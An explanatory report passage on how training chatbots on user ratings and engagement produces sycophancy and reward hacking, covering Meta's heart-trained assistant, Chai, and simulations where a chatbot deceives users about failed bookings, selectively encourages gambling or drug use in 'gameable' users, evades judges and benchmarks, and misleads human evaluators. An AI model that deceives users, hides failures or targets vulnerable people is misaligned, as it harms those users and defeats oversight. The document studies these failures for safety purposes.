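These remedies bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments but don't correct biases that the raters share. Gao and colleagues list this gap between people's choices and their real intent as the main limitation of their experiment. Similarly, an A/B test can reveal that a chatbot has exploited the reward model's mistakes, as happened when Meta trained chatbots on users' reactions, but not that it has learned a bias its users share.

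### Ratings given before the consequences

A person rating advice usually has to guess how well it will work, and the chatbot's response influences that guess. Training on such ratings rewards responses that make users optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that helped simulated customers choose between three products. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' features only by asking. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with more for a cheaper one. When a chatbot was trained on customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average outcome fell below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying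 nothing. The chatbot had learned, among other things, to claim 8K resolution for products that lacked it.

The researchers also trained chatbots on ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing what they had bought. This removes much of the incentive to mislead, because a false claim cannot change what the product actually does. They then compared the two kinds of chatbot with 200 human participants:

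| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between these chatbots. Among people who used the first one, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

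The participants chose from a fixed set of questions with prepared answers, and they were not spending their own money on real televisions. They also found out within minutes whether the product met a clear requirement. When harm is gradual, users have no such moment of discovery, so a second rating would be less likely to expose the harm.

Sometimes users can't see what the chatbot has done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a booking assistant learned to say that a booking had succeeded after its booking tool had failed. The simulated users could not see the error, and they rated the assistant poorly when it admitted one.

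### Changing the user instead of the answer

A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. Williams and colleagues consider this a basic feature of reinforcement learning, because a system trained to earn a reward benefits from influencing the source of that reward. In their simulations, the chatbot learned to influence users even when only 2% of them were susceptible.

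Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied the problem in systems that recommend news. If such a system is scored on how accurately it predicts what people will click, it can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It might strengthen a user's interest in one kind of story, or it might drive away users whose tastes are hard to guess, which would improve the score without changing any individual. Ratings of a flattering chatbot would rise in the same way if users who dislike flattery left.

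An incentive to make later predictions easier can exist without affecting what a system learns, because a system trained only to do well on its next prediction gets no credit for the later ones. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and showed that an outer layer of selection can reveal it. They used population-based training, which trains many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that had ignored the incentive when trained alone often began to pursue it, although the performance measure was the same. In a simulated news service, this selection improved accuracy, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

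The researchers built the simulation so that reading a story always increased interest in similar ones, so it shows how selection can amplify this effect but not how strong the effect is among real readers. They proposed rotating models between separate groups of users so that no model benefits from the changes it caused. This worked on simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

OpenAI ran a similar outer layer of selection by hand when it compared candidate models for its April 2025 update on live users. Even if training rewards one response at a time, such selection can favour a model that makes users more dependent, provided those users return more often before the test ends.

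Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the best-scoring behaviour can depend on how many steps ahead a system counts rewards. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives 100 points for each one after that. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is always to convert him. (Whether the converted Bob's approval should count is a separate question.) Rewarding only the next step would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that shorter horizons can create others. A system trained that way also still gains from anything that pleases users now and does harm later.

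### When is optimisation harmless?

A reward can be wrong without doing any damage. If a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, the extra amount cancels out in the formula and the ranking of responses stays the same. Training also cannot make a trait more common if the base model never shows it, since p(1 − p) is zero. Shapira and colleagues note that a model is largely protected for this reason if it stays confident of the facts whatever the user believes. When corrections score higher than agreement, training on ratings makes the chatbot more honest.

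Random errors in a feedback score are less of a threat than biased ones if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare ("light-tailed"), weakening the penalty for departing from the base model can raise true quality without limit, at least where quality has no upper limit. They concede that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice. They certainly aren't in the case of sycophancy, where the score overrates a particular kind of bad response.

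If very large errors in the reward are more common ("heavy-tailed"), the penalty may not help at all. Suppose that one response in a million receives a mistaken reward of 10,000. A chatbot that gives this response once in every thousand replies raises its mean reward by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the other 999 replies are unchanged. The chatbot's score would be far higher, but it would be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two public reward models they examined. A reward equal to the predicted probability of a thumbs-up cannot have this problem, because it never exceeds 1.

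When errors are less extreme, the penalty limits how far training can go wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a reward that would be disastrous under strong optimisation can still be useful under weak optimisation. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner and did not produce a better chatbot at any given distance from the base model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

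In the worked example, the penalty does little to restrain a slight, consistent bias. Moving from 30% to 54% agreement produces a KL divergence of about 0.12, while generating two responses and keeping the higher-scoring one produces about 0.19. If users with mistaken beliefs sent 5% of all prompts and the chatbot answered the rest as before, the average divergence would be only 0.006. A limit strict enough to prevent that change would also rule out most useful training.

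*Better Call Reward* (2026) records a similar case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

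## What happened when Meta trained chatbots on live user reactions?

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots on the behaviour of live users. In one, Han and colleagues trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions. In the other, Nie and colleagues spent more than a year making Meta's social chatbots more engaging. Both teams ran A/B tests and reported both improvements and problems.

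### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not share users' priorities. An annotator judging a wedding speech, for example, doesn't know the couple or the audience as the user does. Annotators also disagree about what is engaging. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses, reward models trained on those judgements predicted a randomly chosen annotator's judgement only about 60% of the time, hardly better than an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%.

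Users of Meta AI can react to a response with a heart by holding a finger on it. They do this for only about 0.1% of messages, but the assistant has enough users that Han and colleagues could build a training set of a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. The researchers liked hearts because the sentiment is unambiguous and because users who give them tend to keep using the assistant.

New users counted as staying if they were still active on days 8 to 14 after first using Meta AI. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages that a user hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for other first-day behaviour, such as the number of prompts.

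This correlation is a weak reason to train on hearts. People who already like a chatbot will both heart its messages and come back, so the correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes anyone stay. The effect is also tiny at realistic rates, because ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. The largest increase Meta later achieved was 0.028 percentage points and, even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of their staying by only about 0.02% at the estimated rate.

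The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score responses from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests, so the company could estimate a new version's appeal before any user tried it. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals because users seldom heart a refusal. The researchers expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style.

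### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
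| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, a million responses from the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the aggressive version earned about 1,280.

The reported falls in helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are hard to interpret because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that annotators would prefer a typical baseline response about 56% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users, but taste is a less convincing explanation for the extra safety violations. Helpfulness and safety both got somewhat worse, although the paper's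 introduction describes the gain in hearts as "maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The goodbyes arose because users often heart a message as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model scored farewells highly. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because a good conversation leads people to part warmly and leave a heart, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't make the conversation good. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version responded with repeated farewells.

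Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version's use of "bye" nearly tripled, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user greeted it partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

An earlier experiment by the same team could not have revealed this problem. It tested whether ratings of single responses could teach a reward model to rank alternatives. The researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the annotator had preferred it. Accuracy dropped by only 3%. But the annotators had compared two responses at the same point in a conversation, so their labels, unlike hearts, could not depend on when a response came.

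The goodbyes, though the most obvious fault, explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If a message containing "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Farewells that don't use the word "bye" may add a little more. Most of the rise probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

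Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A cheerful reply may be what someone wants from a companion, but it may also replace a frank remark about a relationship that is going badly, and a heart doesn't distinguish between the two. Han and colleagues checked the change in tone by reading examples and running a sentiment classifier, but they acknowledge that this could miss subtler changes. Users' reactions determine what the reward favours, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they have trained the chatbot to do.

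The paper does not report how long the A/B test ran or whether users of the new versions were more likely to stay, although retention was one reason given for choosing hearts. To address the goodbyes, it suggests rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, an approach the team had not yet tried.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie and colleagues worked on chatbots that play characters people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. They developed 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards, and tested each of the later eight on live users for seven days.

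As with Meta AI, the main reward came from paid annotators' choices, but these annotators picked the more engaging of two responses instead of the more helpful one. The team considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward. However, a reward model trained on annotators' choices soon went out of date. One trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 correctly predicted choices from the next three batches of interactive chats, the last from December, only 50% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team kept collecting comparisons and retraining.

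Before each launch, the team also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. It tracked separate win rates for conversations with real users and conversations with internal testers.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
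| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The last two columns give the change in engagement in each A/B test. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, since version 8 had slightly lower breadth. Several of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Adding image generation in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, which accounts for nearly all of that version's improvement, so not all the gains came from better conversation.

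### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the best win rate of any version on user traffic, where it appeared far better than its predecessor, but it was the only version after launch to reduce depth. Its win rate on the other set of conversations had dropped to 43.7%, a warning sign because it meant the new version appeared worse than its predecessor there. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards responses that the reward model could not judge reliably, a case of the overoptimisation described in the previous section.

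Afterwards, the team began aiming for a win rate of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a sign of overfitting. It also began treating a large gap between the internal and user figures as a warning.

The gap between the two win rates is a more convincing warning sign than the 65% limit. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A strict 65% limit on the win rate for user traffic would have stopped version 11, which was one of the most successful versions. It would also have stopped version 14, which exceeded 65% after the team had set the limit, although the paper says that versions 13 to 15 respected it. Still, the team chose both warning signs after a single failure, so nobody knows how often they would miss another.

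Meta also had a pairwise reward model, which reads two responses together and picks the better one. The team used it to evaluate versions but not to guide reinforcement learning. It did not reveal a problem with version 12, which it preferred on 66.8% of user prompts. Meta had trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, so they may have made the same mistakes. A second reward model is a better check if its training data come from different people or conversations. Even then, if users and internal testers both enjoy flattery, both win rates will rise together and the gap between them will stay small.

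### Four biases in predicted ratings

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do after a response, such as give a thumbs up or keep talking. In a small study, these predictions generally rose from version 7 to version 12, so they gave no clear warning of the failure. The team decided that the predictions were unsafe to optimise directly with reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

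Users often don't rate a clarifying question but give a thumbs up to the answer that follows it. A model trained on those ratings favours long answers over questions, even when it needs more information. If someone with diabetes asks for a diet plan without mentioning the condition, a question that reveals it would get no rating, while a long and unsuitable plan might get a thumbs up.

Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta AI learned to say goodbye because of this habit. Nie and colleagues connect the habit with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

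The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the kind of conversation alone. If romantic conversations get better ratings, the model might give a higher score to a reply that turns an ordinary conversation romantic, though the paper does not report this.

Lastly, the predictors relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. A user who is already delighted may approve of a mediocre reply, and a model that learns from that approval credits the latest reply with satisfaction that earlier replies produced.

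The team kept two of the predictors in a smaller role: the ones that estimate whether a user will give a thumbs up and whether they will continue the conversation. The team generates several responses to a prompt, ranks them partly by these predictions, and uses the best as examples for the next version to imitate. This limits how far training can push the chatbot towards higher ratings, but it still favours responses that people are likely to approve of.

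Correcting a reward model may not be enough to stop an unwanted habit. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history, because chatbots imitate the style of earlier messages. Alternatively, responses with emojis may have had warmer wording, which still earned a higher score. By the covariance formula in the previous section, a trait can spread if it tends to appear alongside others that raise the score, even if the trait itself is removed before scoring.

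### What a week of engagement leaves out

Nie and colleagues describe their product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they publish no measure of users' well-being. They track engagement, annotators' preferences, standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and response features such as length, formatting, tone and needless refusals. They also describe safety checks that each version had to pass. They do not report asking users whether they felt less lonely, slept enough or regretted the time they spent.

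Some of the improvements could hide a problem. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share that avoided a preachy tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. These may be real improvements, since many people find it tiresome when chatbots lecture, but both figures would also rise if a chatbot stopped objecting to its users' bad ideas.

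Meta caught the goodbyes because they were obvious in the transcripts, and it caught version 12 because engagement fell. A version that increased engagement by making lonely people more dependent would have passed both checks. There is no evidence that any of Meta's versions did this, but a 19% rise in depth could mean either that people were enjoying better conversations or that they were finding it harder to stop.

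A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people tire of a new version or gradually see less of their friends. If each version's gain in depth had lasted, people who used the chatbots would have been using them roughly three-quarters more by version 15 than at launch. That is a rough calculation, and Nie and colleagues caution that model updates were not the only reason for the product's growth. But a change of that size could affect people's lives in ways that none of the one-week tests would detect.

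An older experiment suggests that short tests can mislead a company even about engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and characters, trained reward models on users' behaviour. The chatbot then generated several candidate replies, typically four, and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. The company reported conversations up to 70% longer. It also followed new users for thirty days, comparing chatbots that used three versions of the reward with one that used none.

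Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users did not ask to regenerate made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%. A company that ranked these rewards by conversation length would have put first the one that improved retention least. The retention gains also kept growing over the month, so a one-week test would have understated them.

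Explicit ratings were less useful to Chai because 84.3% of them were the top score, four stars. Training a reward model to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, which was within the margin of error. Training it to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars, and so to avoid bad replies, lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%.

Long conversations are an ambiguous sign in other chatbots too. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, who had the longest sessions returned for fewer sessions. This is a correlation and may reflect differences between users. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that optimising chatbots for conversation length tended to make their messages more controversial and unfriendly, while optimising for users' sentiment or reactions tended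 to make them less so. Hearts may therefore be a safer target than length for tone, even though training on them led Meta AI to end conversations early.

Journalists exposed a much more serious problem with Meta's chatbots, which was that they engaged in sexual talk with minors. When the Wall Street Journal asked the company about this in spring 2025, Meta accused the reporters of forcing "fringe" scenarios, according to 404 Media. 404 Media also noted that minors could no longer use AI Studio, the product that Nie and colleagues had been improving. That August, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it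 had removed them, PC Gamer reported.

Nothing published links these conversations to engagement training, and the document suggests that the rules themselves were at fault. But a child's sexual conversation with a chatbot counts toward breadth and depth like any other use of the product, so neither measure could have revealed the problem. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until an updated version was ready, according to the Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

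## Can a model learn to mislead only the users who reward it?

A company that tracks average ratings can miss harm to a small group of users. If those users rate the harmful responses highly, training on ratings can teach a chatbot to treat them worse than everyone else. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in the simulations mentioned earlier. They call a user gameable if a chatbot can get good ratings from that user by harmful means. In their best-known experiment, only 2% of users were gameable, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users' dangerous habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

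### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Each round of their own training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 openings for these conversations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.
2. A second language model played the user and rated each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
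3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. They trained the chatbot to make responses like the first group more likely and responses like the second group less likely. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can learn from single rated responses and does not need pairs.

They repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. The loop imitates a company that releases a chatbot, collects ratings, retrains it and releases it again. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one.

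Nobody gave the chatbot examples of harmful advice to copy. It found that advice through random variation in its own responses, usually within a few rounds. The researchers built four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
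| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure about a risky step, such as trying gambling or skipping medication | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

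In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work, selling it, and replacing it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested ways to keep colleagues from noticing.

The chatbot that advised on actions could raise its ratings by changing what the user did. After the chatbot's first reply, a language model estimated how likely the user was to take the risky step, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether the user did. Users who took the step had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore learned to persuade users by omitting the drawbacks.

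### When only 2% of users are gameable

At first, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, because many people who seek help would rather hear a difficult truth than have someone endorse a habit they want to break. So they reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users.

Each conversation now began with a short profile of the user's age, job, history and character, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Only the gameable users rewarded encouragement when they rated responses.

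Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage that group and advise the others properly. This effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. When given two users who differed only in character traits, the chatbot encouraged one and helped the other.

Being a small minority does not protect these users. Under the formula for ideal training given earlier, the chatbot's responses to a prompt depend only on the rewards for responses to that prompt. If the prompt includes the user's profile, it makes no difference that 98% of people would have rated the same response badly. A small group supplies fewer training examples, so the chatbot may take longer to learn how to exploit it, but the incentive is just as strong.

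Selecting the best-rated conversations can also give a minority of users more influence. Conversations with gameable users would be 2% of a single pool, but if they were the best rated, they would make up about a third of the top sixteenth. Real ratings may have a similar bias, since people tend to rate after a strong experience.

### Why the average barely moves

Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's users approve of 80% of its responses, both before and after an update. The other 2% are gameable, and the update raises their approval from 50% to 95% by telling them what they want to hear. Average approval was

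0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4%

and becomes

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 95% = 80.3%

The company sees a rise of 0.9 percentage points. An A/B test would need roughly 31,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the difference would count in favour of the update. On a service with 100 million users, the harm would affect 2 million people.

Breaking the ratings down by type of user might not reveal the harm either. The gameable users would go from the least satisfied group to the most satisfied, and a company looking for problems usually starts with the unhappy users.

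Now suppose that the chatbot encouraged everyone, and that ordinary users approved of this only 10% of the time:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 80% | 50% | 79.4% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 95% | 80.3% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 95% | 11.7% |

The company would notice the last chatbot at once. Targeting gets the highest average of the three and prevents the complaints that would have exposed the problem.

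### Checks that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions with added hints, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, it gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes unfinished sentences.

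Training often had no effect on these scores, even when every user had been gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. None of these tests covered what the chatbot would tell a gullible person who wants to start gambling again. The harmful behaviour did spread to some situations outside training. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings. But the behaviour did not spread to quiz questions or unfinished sentences.

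Questioning the chatbot about its principles didn't expose the problem. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy chatbot, trained with users of whom 10% were gameable, whether recommending substance use was ever excusable. It said it never was, yet it reliably recommended drugs when a profile contained the traits of a gameable user. Security researchers call this hidden, triggered behaviour a backdoor. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings.

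The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by adding public safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a company relying on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked. The scores probably improved more than the behaviour because the safety data resembled the benchmarks more than it resembled conversations with gameable users.

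They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering stopped the booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The judge could see that the tool had failed, and its instructions explicitly described hiding such errors as deception. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than a lie about a ticket, which the user will discover at the airport, because someone who decides not to travel may never learn that the tool failed.

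Omissions are also a problem in current models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. Users cannot mark down omissions they cannot see, but it is not established that user feedback caused the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the same fault among the main findings of the models' safety report.

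### Where judge models worked

GPT-4o-mini was good at recognising harm in therapy talk and politics, where the bad responses were blatant. The conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. It did poorly on bookings and advice on actions, where a response could mislead by leaving out information.

Even in the two easier settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour although the judge could recognise harmful conversations. The judge removed the worst examples, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and then produced worse responses than those it had trained on. A judge can therefore be more useful for checking a finished chatbot than for cleaning its training data.

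To find targeted harm, the judge has to read conversations with the people the chatbot targets. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the chatbot can check it on conversations like these. An outside tester who writes a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably never trigger the behaviour.

The judge may also need information about the user. When the researchers removed the traits that marked people as gullible, GPT-4o-mini stopped labeling some encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful. They estimate that this capped the measurable rate of harm at about 85%. "Treat yourself" is harmless advice for most people, so a judge given only the reply can easily approve it.

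The researchers asked the chatbot to examine its motives in a private scratchpad before answering. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but with one methamphetamine user it also wrote that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. Such passages are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of intent, because the instructions repeatedly pressed the chatbot for deeper motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

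### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated gameable users liked harmful encouragement because the researchers had told the model playing them to respond that way, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, and that their argument requires only a small minority of such users. They expect that minority to exist partly because people enjoy validation and may give their ratings before they experience the consequences. They did not train on real users' feedback because it would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

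That reply works well for therapy talk, the only setting in which the researchers tested the 2% mixture. They suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot giving advice on actions could also learn to pick out the users most likely to enjoy a risky step. In the booking setting, no user can see the failed tool call, so the result does not depend on a gullible minority. However, it requires a tool that fails every time, which people would soon notice in a real product.

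A small group's feedback also has less influence in real training. The simulated users rated every message, whereas the Google developers described earlier rated about 0.6% of turns. At that rate, a group making up 2% of users would leave about 12 ratings per 100,000 responses across all users. A large service would still collect many of these ratings, but OpenAI and Meta combined user approval with other rewards, which might outweigh a small group's preferences. Williams and colleagues tested safety data and filters, but not a separate reward for honesty or good advice.

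The size of the model is a less serious objection. The researchers repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those models too. They are all small by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might follow its safety training more reliably, but it might also be better at identifying which users will reward flattery.

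The conversations were also very short, with only one or two chatbot replies. Training over as many as ten replies became unstable and did not significantly increase harm. So although the study is good evidence that training can lead a chatbot to target a minority of users, it provides little evidence about harm that builds up over months of use.

### Would real users be so easy to identify?

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes the chatbot's task easier, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red, and it learned faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

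Another version of the experiment removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled when it could reply only once, but had no trouble when it could reply twice. When the two groups' openings were identical, it had to rely on how people responded during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

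However, the reported results for these cues come from populations in which half the users were gameable. A rare group is much harder to target. In the invented example above, encouraging a gameable user raises approval by 45 percentage points, while encouraging anyone else lowers it by 70. Encouragement therefore raises expected approval only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 70 ÷ (45 + 70), or about 61%. To reach that threshold, a cue must be about 1.6 times as common among gameable users as among other users if half of all users are gameable, and about 76 times as common if 2% are.

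Outside a simulation, a liking for red would rarely be such a strong cue, but a long record of asking the chatbot for permission and following its advice might be. Memory features and long conversations also give a chatbot many weak cues that it could combine, so the risk of targeting probably grows as products become more personal. Weak cues would also produce mistakes like those in the 20% of conversations above, and the people harmed by mistake might give a thumbs down when gameable users would not.

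Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was Chai, whose engagement experiments the previous section described. This suggests that training on feedback may have contributed, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has shown that the training caused those responses.

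### Misleading real evaluators

The evidence from real people is better for a simpler claim, that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and paid people to check the chatbots' work.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading the chatbot's argument for one of them. The researchers trained one chatbot with a reward model built from earlier judgements of such arguments, and another with a general one built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses to their own prompts. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their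 own tests.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The chatbots' actual accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers.

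The chatbots had become better at defending mistakes. On the reading questions, they invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not one from the untrained model that passed 58.3%.

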